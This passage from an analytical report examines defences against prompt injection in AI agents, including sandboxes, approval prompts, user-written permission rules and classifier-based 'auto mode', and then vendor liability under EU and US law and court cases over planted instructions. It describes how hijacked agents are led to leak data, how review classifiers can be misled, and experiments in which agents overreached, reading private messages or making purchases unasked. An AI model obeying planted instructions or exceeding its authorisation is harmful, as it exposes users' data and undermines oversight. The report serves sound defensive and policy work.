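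Sandboxes bring back some approval prompts. When a task needs something outside the sandbox's limits, many agents ask to run the command again without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind push people to turn the sandbox off. A company therefore has to fit the limits to the work its staff do, and Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance".

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that moves most of the user's decisions to the end of the job. The agent can change files freely, but the system holds the changes separately until the user reviews them together. It interrupts the user earlier only when the agent tries to open something sensitive, such as a private access key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, the agent needed less input from the user and succeeded as often as before. In 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects,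 the agent detected and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. This approach works well for deleted or altered files, but it can't help with an email to an outsider, which the user has to judge before the agent sends it.

For actions like that, the prompt has to show what the action will actually do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Hossain and colleagues' design takes the file and recipient shown in the prompt from a record kept by ordinary software, because a hijacked agent could misdescribe its action. The design also calls for a second check if the details change after the user approves them. The system must also verify that the approval comes from the user, which is why Zapier authenticated its confirmation step in 2023.

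### Rules that users write themselves

In the experiment mentioned earlier, rules set in advance protected people less well than the alternatives did, even though people can make such rules calmly, before the agent starts work. For that experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

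One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model approved some actions and sent the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, and those with help from the model blocked 53.9%. Those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

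Some of the difference in approvals comes from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private data didn't get a request to read messages, so those who answered it were more permissive. But even counting everyone, the agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules, compared with 12 of the 34 who approved each action. People who wrote rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk.

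The "never" rules in the experiment stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered, and no planted text could have overridden them, but people didn't write many. A vendor could suggest a few firm ones, such as never sending bank details to a new contact, instead of offering "ask" as a comfortable middle option. Yan's agent overreached without an attacker, though, and some of what Yan counted as overreach was plainly welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Yan also assigned some later participants straight to the rule-writing group to even up the numbers, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

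### Letting software answer the prompts

Vendors have started to take most of these decisions away from users. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on its individual and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. In this mode, described earlier, an AI model (a classifier) blocks actions that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorise.

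Anthropic restricts what the classifier reads to make it harder for an attacker to fool both the classifier and the agent. The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, nor the agent's explanations. If a planted instruction tells the agent to send a password file to an unknown address, the classifier sees only the attempt to send it and the user's messages, which never asked for that. The separation isn't complete, because the attacker can still influence the wording of the action.

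In the study of paid testers, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. An earlier version of the classifier did worse on a harder test, missing 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real work at Anthropic. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a far smaller share than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused.

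Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode's classifier helps. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Codex's automatic reviewer greatly reduced the share of successful attacks on that model, from 19.03% to 5.83%, but did not stop them all.

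In real use, among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A second limitation is that another AI model graded the harm. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but isn't convincing on its own.

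For most people, the automated reviewer is probably safer than prompts they don't read. Anthropic conceded in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for people who do read them, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users also no longer see the decisions, which Michael and Roesner criticized in automatic review generally.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users have more reason to pay attention to a prompt that appears only then than to the ninetieth routine request of the day. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that software should decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a person, explaining what evidence is missing. An email assistant could then reply to colleagues without asking, but ask before sending a stranger a file whose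 contents it couldn't trace. None of these experiments tested whether people would judge such rare requests well, and Li and colleagues' study gives reason for doubt, since 85% of attacks in its email task went unnoticed even with a well-timed alert.

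## Does warning the user discharge the vendor's responsibility?

A warning usually does not discharge the vendor's responsibility. Designers of dangerous machinery first redesign the machine, then put guards on it, and use warnings only for the danger that remains. European and American product law broadly follow the same order. But few of these rules clearly cover a hijacked AI assistant yet, and no court appears to have decided whether a vendor must pay for harm caused by prompt injection.

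### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then inform people

ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, puts warnings last in the order of steps for reducing risk. Suppose a packing machine has exposed gears that can catch an operator's sleeve. The designer first tries to do without the gears. If the machine needs them, the designer covers them. Signs and instructions then deal with the risks that remain, such as when somebody takes the cover off to clean the machine.

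Information comes last because it relies on people more than a cover does. A cover protects operators who are tired, new or unable to read the sign. A sign works only if someone notices it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and can do what it says. If people manage each step 80% of the time (an invented figure) and the steps are independent, the sign works about 41% of the time. In several of the experiments with AI agents, people did worse than that.

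The responses to prompt injection fit into this order as follows.

| Response | Place in the order | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a capability | Removes the hazard | The vendor offers the same capability in another product |
| Safer default | A guard that is in place on delivery | People take it off to do ordinary work |
| Administrator control over a feature that starts on | A guard that the customer has to fit | Nobody fits it |
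| Approval prompt | Partly a guard, partly information | People approve without checking |
| Warning | Information | People don't see it or can't act on it |

Retraining the model also belongs near the top, since it changes the product itself, but it makes the hazard smaller without removing it.

A guard on an AI agent needs more upkeep than one on a machine, because attackers look for gaps in it. The hazard may also be what people are paying for. An email agent has to read strangers' messages, much as a saw has to have a blade. Saw makers aren't expected to remove the blade, but they can't replace the guard with a warning on the box. Similarly, a vendor need not withdraw every risky feature, but it should look for a workable guard before it relies on a warning.

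### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society spends the least on accidents and their prevention combined.

Vendors can prevent many prompt injection attacks at lower cost than anyone else. Suppose a vendor could spend $500,000 to stop its assistant from loading images from unknown servers, but instead asks a million users to spend five minutes each learning to spot suspicious images. That would take about 83,000 hours, worth $1.7 million at $20 an hour, and many users would still miss the attack. Every new user would also need to learn the same thing, whereas the vendor would make its change only once.

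The security specialist Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company can't escape a promise or mistake by blaming its software. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace people with AI just to avoid responsibility. This is persuasive for a business that puts a chatbot in front of its customers. It is less useful when an employer buys an email agent from a vendor, because the employer deployed the agent but only the vendor can change the model.

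One reply is that users differ in the risk they accept, and a developer working on a test project may want an unrestricted agent. If the vendor had to compensate everyone for every loss, it would raise its prices, and cautious users would help pay for reckless users' losses. This is a good reason to let people choose, but only when the person choosing also bears the loss.

Administrators can also reply that they know their own data better than a vendor does. A hospital knows which shared folder holds patient records, while a vendor would have to inspect the folder to find out, so the administrator is better placed to keep an agent out of it. The vendor is better placed to prevent flaws in the agent's design, since no administrator could have known that Claude Cowork's approved domain would accept uploads to a stranger's account. It is sensible to make each party responsible for the decisions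 it has the information to make.

The strongest practical objection to withdrawing a feature is that everyone loses its benefit. In the earlier worked example, a million sessions a month led to 90 thefts. Suppose each theft costs its victim $10,000 and each session saves a user $3 worth of time. The feature then provides $3 million of benefit a month and causes $900,000 of losses, so withdrawing it would make people worse off overall. But if closing the outbound channel stops the thefts and removes 5% of the benefit, users keep $2.85 million of benefit a month and have no theft losses.

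Whether the vendor looks for that better option depends on who pays. A vendor that has to cover the $900,000 has a strong reason to close the channel, while one that only has to publish a warning saves nothing by closing it and may lose customers who miss the feature. Making vendors pay wouldn't ban the product, since they could keep it as it is and compensate the victims if that were cheapest.

### What European law requires

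Three European laws bear on the question, and each was at a different stage in early December 2026.

| Law | Main point | Products covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Design out risks first, then control them, then inform | "High-risk" AI systems | In force, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sell products with a secure default configuration | Most software and hardware that connects to a device or network | In force, but the main duties start on 11 December 2027 |
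| Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by defective products | Products including software and AI systems | Covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |

Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to the engineers' order. The current text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 9*, requires a provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The provider must then control the risks it can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. The residual risk must be "acceptable". The provider must also consider how much technical knowledge it can expect those organisations to have, which makes it harder to justify leaving a difficult security decision to a customer with no security staff.

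Most assistants that read email or browse the web fall outside this rule, because Article 9 covers only high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned. An agent that ranks job applicants could qualify, and its provider would then have to manage the risk of hidden instructions in CVs. In 2026 the European Union postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in such fields, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

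A vendor might try to keep a general-purpose assistant out of the high-risk category by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject this where the vendor's examples or marketing promote the forbidden use. Under the draft, any limits on use should be clear and consistent across everything the vendor publishes. The draft isn't binding and concerns classification, not prompt injection, but the same reasoning would count against a vendor that advertises an agent for organising files while its help page tells users to keep sensitive files away from it.

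The Cyber Resilience Act covers more of the relevant products. It requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration", where applicable under their risk assessment, and to limit the ways an attacker can get in. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act separately requires manufacturers to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks, so providing this information doesn't replace the secure configuration.

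An agentic browser or desktop assistant would probably count as a product under the Act, together with the remote servers it depends on, but a chatbot available only through a website probably wouldn't. The Act also doesn't define how cautious a default has to be for an AI agent. A vendor might argue that an agent with a good detector is secure by default even with full access to a mailbox, while a regulator might expect sending email to be off by default. It won't be clear which reading prevails until authorities begin to apply the rule.

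### Warnings on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates a 1985 product liability law. It makes manufacturers liable for certain harm caused by a defective product, even if they weren't careless. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, confirms that it extends to AI systems and to software used as an online service. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The original text applied to products placed on the market after that date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start forward by one day. Older products stay under the old law, although a substantial software update can count as a new product.

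The directive's introductory text, repeated in Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards*, explains that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning still matters to some extent, because courts must consider how a manufacturer presents a product, and a clear notice can change what people reasonably expect from it. But a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

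Other parts of the directive would also help a victim of prompt injection. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when an outsider exploits the defect. Unless a member state has removed the defence, a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A vendor that has published a warning about prompt injection would find that hard to prove.

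The directive covers only some kinds of harm, including death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. If a hijacked agent deletes Alice's family photographs and she has to pay somebody to recover them, she might have a claim. If it sends her private emails to a stranger, the breach of privacy doesn't by itself give her a claim under the directive, although she might have one under data protection law. Her employer can't claim under the directive, because it compensates only individuals. It therefore largely excludes the theft of company data, which worries most administrators.

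### The American rule on avoidable dangers

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts often consult the *Restatements* of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The 1965 version let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, and treated a product as not defective if it was safe for anyone who did so. Under the 1998 version, by contrast, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design generally has to do so, and a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place isn't an adequate substitute.

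The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, although a prominent label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the jury had evidence that a different design for the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion and that competitors already used one. The mechanic's failure to follow the label could reduce the damages, but the label didn't make the design safe.

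A victim of prompt injection could try the same argument. In the University of Washington tests, three of seven browsers kept embedded content away from their agents, which suggests that the other vendors had a safer design available. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode shows that OpenAI can close most outbound channels, so a customer who lost data with the mode off could ask why it wasn't on. OpenAI would answer that the mode removes features most people want, and that a safer design must also be reasonable. It could add that vendors would offer fewer optional protections if courts used them as evidence against the vendors. Both answers have some force, but they are weaker when the restriction is narrow and barely affects users.

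A court may never reach that debate, because product liability law may not apply. It traditionally covers physical goods, and American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a claim proceed that treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product, at least for defects in the app's design. Product liability law also usually doesn't compensate purely financial losses, and data theft often involves no injury or property damage. The customer would then depend on contract law, under a contract the vendor wrote.

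Negligence law may not fit well either. It makes a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether that is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an AI agent will harm other people. A vendor might retrain its model, add detectors and restrict the agent's access, and a planted email could still get through. The victim would then bear the loss unless the law imposed strict liability, which would make the vendor pay regardless of fault.

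Plaintiffs can challenge both a product's design and its warnings. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists defective design and failure to warn as separate claims, each under both strict liability and negligence. The case is pending. If courts keep the claims separate, a good warning could defeat the failure-to-warn claim without affecting the design claim.

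### Official advice and the vendors' contracts

In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published secure-by-design principles. Under these principles, software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, be transparent and accountable, and have senior leaders who treat security as a business priority. CISA wants products to be secure out of the box at no extra charge, and compares this to the seat belts included in every new car. It also wants manufacturers to replace "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing safe default settings.

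By that standard, ServiceNow's clarified documentation on its AI agents was a hardening guide, and Salesforce's enforced list of trusted addresses came closer to the seat belt. Vendors that keep their most precise controls for their largest customers may fall short of the principle about extra charges. OpenAI does better with Lockdown Mode, which it offers even on free accounts. But CISA's principles are voluntary, and customers cannot sue a vendor for ignoring them.

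The vendors' contracts mostly limit the vendors' liability. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for users outside Europe provided the service "as is" and capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could therefore recover at most $240, even if a hijacked agent had caused $10,000 of damage. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label also excludes the marked features from its standard warranties.

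The newsletter secureagentics argues that AI providers sell technology with known and unfixable flaws, disclaim liability in their terms and leave the customer to pay. That fairly describes the standard contracts, but large customers can negotiate better terms, and courts don't enforce every disclaimer, particularly against consumers. A customer on standard terms would still have to go to court to find out whether the disclaimer is enforceable, which few people will do over a few thousand dollars.

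Some limit on a vendor's liability is defensible. A vendor charging $20 a month can't insure every bank account its customers might connect, and unlimited liability could leave only the richest companies able to sell agents. But a cap unrelated to the vendor's precautions protects a careless company as much as a careful one. A contract could instead raise the cap when the vendor's own safeguard fails, and keep it low when the customer has switched that safeguard off.

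### What courts have decided

In the decided cases on prompt injection, courts have punished people who planted instructions. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided in Connecticut on 6 August 2026, a man representing himself hid white text in his court filings that told any AI system to agree with him. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that the judge noticed odd white space while reading the filings on paper and could find no earlier American decision directly addressing such conduct. After the court warned him, the man hid more messages, which he later called a joke.

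*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) describes a court that first warned a plaintiff. When the warning failed, the judge punished his attempt at prompt injection by withdrawing his right to file electronically. He must now file on paper, but his case can continue. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the injected text had no effect on any ruling.

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a similar Brazilian case from May, in which a court fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim. The paper cites no ruling on whether an AI vendor owes anything to the victim of an attack, and none appears to exist. It does warn American lawyers that relying on a manipulated AI summary could breach their professional duties of competence and supervision. So the duty to check may fall on the user even when the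 weakness is in the vendor's product.

Suing the attacker is fairer than suing the vendor or the user, but it rarely helps. The litigant in Connecticut had put his name on the document, but someone who plants instructions on a web page may be anonymous, in another country or unable to pay damages.

A German case bears more directly on warnings. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google liable for AI search summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users should check the results. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that the court found Google's disclaimer insufficient and noted that only Google could correct the system behind the summaries, a point close to the cheapest-preventer argument.

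The publishers were also outsiders. A disclaimer for the search engine's users gave the publishers no way to protect themselves, just as a notice to a mailbox's owner does not protect the people whose letters are in it. But the ruling concerned false statements, not a security failure, and Schneier treats it as one that may not hold. A search summary is also more clearly the vendor's own statement than an email that a hijacked agent sends from a customer's account.

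Courts have been unwilling to let companies treat software as a separate party. Schneier recounts that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but still had to honour a discount the chatbot had promised. That case concerned the company using the chatbot rather than its vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, described by the law firm FKKS, an American court let discrimination claims proceed against the vendor of a hiring tool, on the theory that the vendor had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. That theory might not extend to the vendor of an assistant that only helps with email.

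More legal decisions may follow. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported in September that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over attacks by its own agents, and that Anthropic had described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both American parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, to give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. Neither the lawsuit nor the proposal settles who should pay when text planted by a stranger takes over an agent that had been working normally.

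### Five tests for a protective measure

The engineering order, the argument about cost and the law suggest five questions to ask about any measure a vendor takes:

1. Does it close an attack path, or at least narrow one?
2. Does the protection hold when no expert is paying attention?
3. Does whoever receives the decision have the knowledge and power to make it?
4. Is the product still useful to someone who makes the safe choice?
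5. Does the vendor still bear a cost if the measure fails?

The question about attack paths comes from the engineers' preference for removing hazards. A measure passes if there is a specific step that an attacker could take before the change and now can't take, or can take less often. Blocking images from unknown servers passes, but a sentence in the terms of service about the risks of AI doesn't. Advice to use an agent while logged out of one's accounts can pass, but only for the people who follow it. A measure may also close one path and leave an equally easy one open, so one should compare everything an attacker could do before and after the change.

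Protection that depends on an expert's attention is weak because, like a warning, it can fail when that attention lapses. If the administrator who reviews a company's new connectors leaves and the reviews stop, connectors that are off by default stay off, but those that are on by default run unreviewed. Automatic protection also needs maintenance, as the expired domain on Salesforce's trusted list showed, but the vendor can do that work once for all its customers.

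In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea of the cheapest preventer by asking which party was in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. That party needs both knowledge and power. An employee may know that a mailbox holds confidential contracts but be unable to change the connector's settings, while an administrator may control the settings but not know how often the model follows planted instructions. A vendor can help by publishing attack success rates and by asking customers about things they know, such as whether an agent needs to write to anyone outside the company.

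Power also requires that the control works as labelled. A proposed class action against Perplexity concerns a setting in Comet that lets users turn off access to their browsing history. The plaintiffs allege that the browser kept sending the full addresses of the pages they visited, according to International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026). The case is about privacy, not prompt injection, and the allegation is unproven. If it is true, those users knew enough to make a choice and made one, but it had no effect.

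Usefulness belongs on the list because people turn off protections that stop them from working. If the only safe way to use an email agent is to keep it away from email, most customers will ignore the advice, and the vendor can predict this. An agent that reads mail and drafts replies but lets the user send them still saves much of the work. Including usefulness also prevents a vendor from meeting the standard with a product that is secure only because it does nothing. A safe setting is useful enough if a typical customer could accept it and still have a reason to use the product. Requiring that every user keep every function would rule out any restriction.

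The cost of an attack to the vendor affects how hard it works to prevent the next one, though not whether the current attack succeeds. That cost could be compensation, a fine, a refund or a warranty that covers the risky feature. Losing customers is also a cost, but a limited one, because an assistant's answers may give no sign of a theft, as Lan and colleagues found, and customers can't leave or sue over a theft they never discover. A duty to keep logs and tell customers about suspected hijackings would therefore make any other form of liability more effective.
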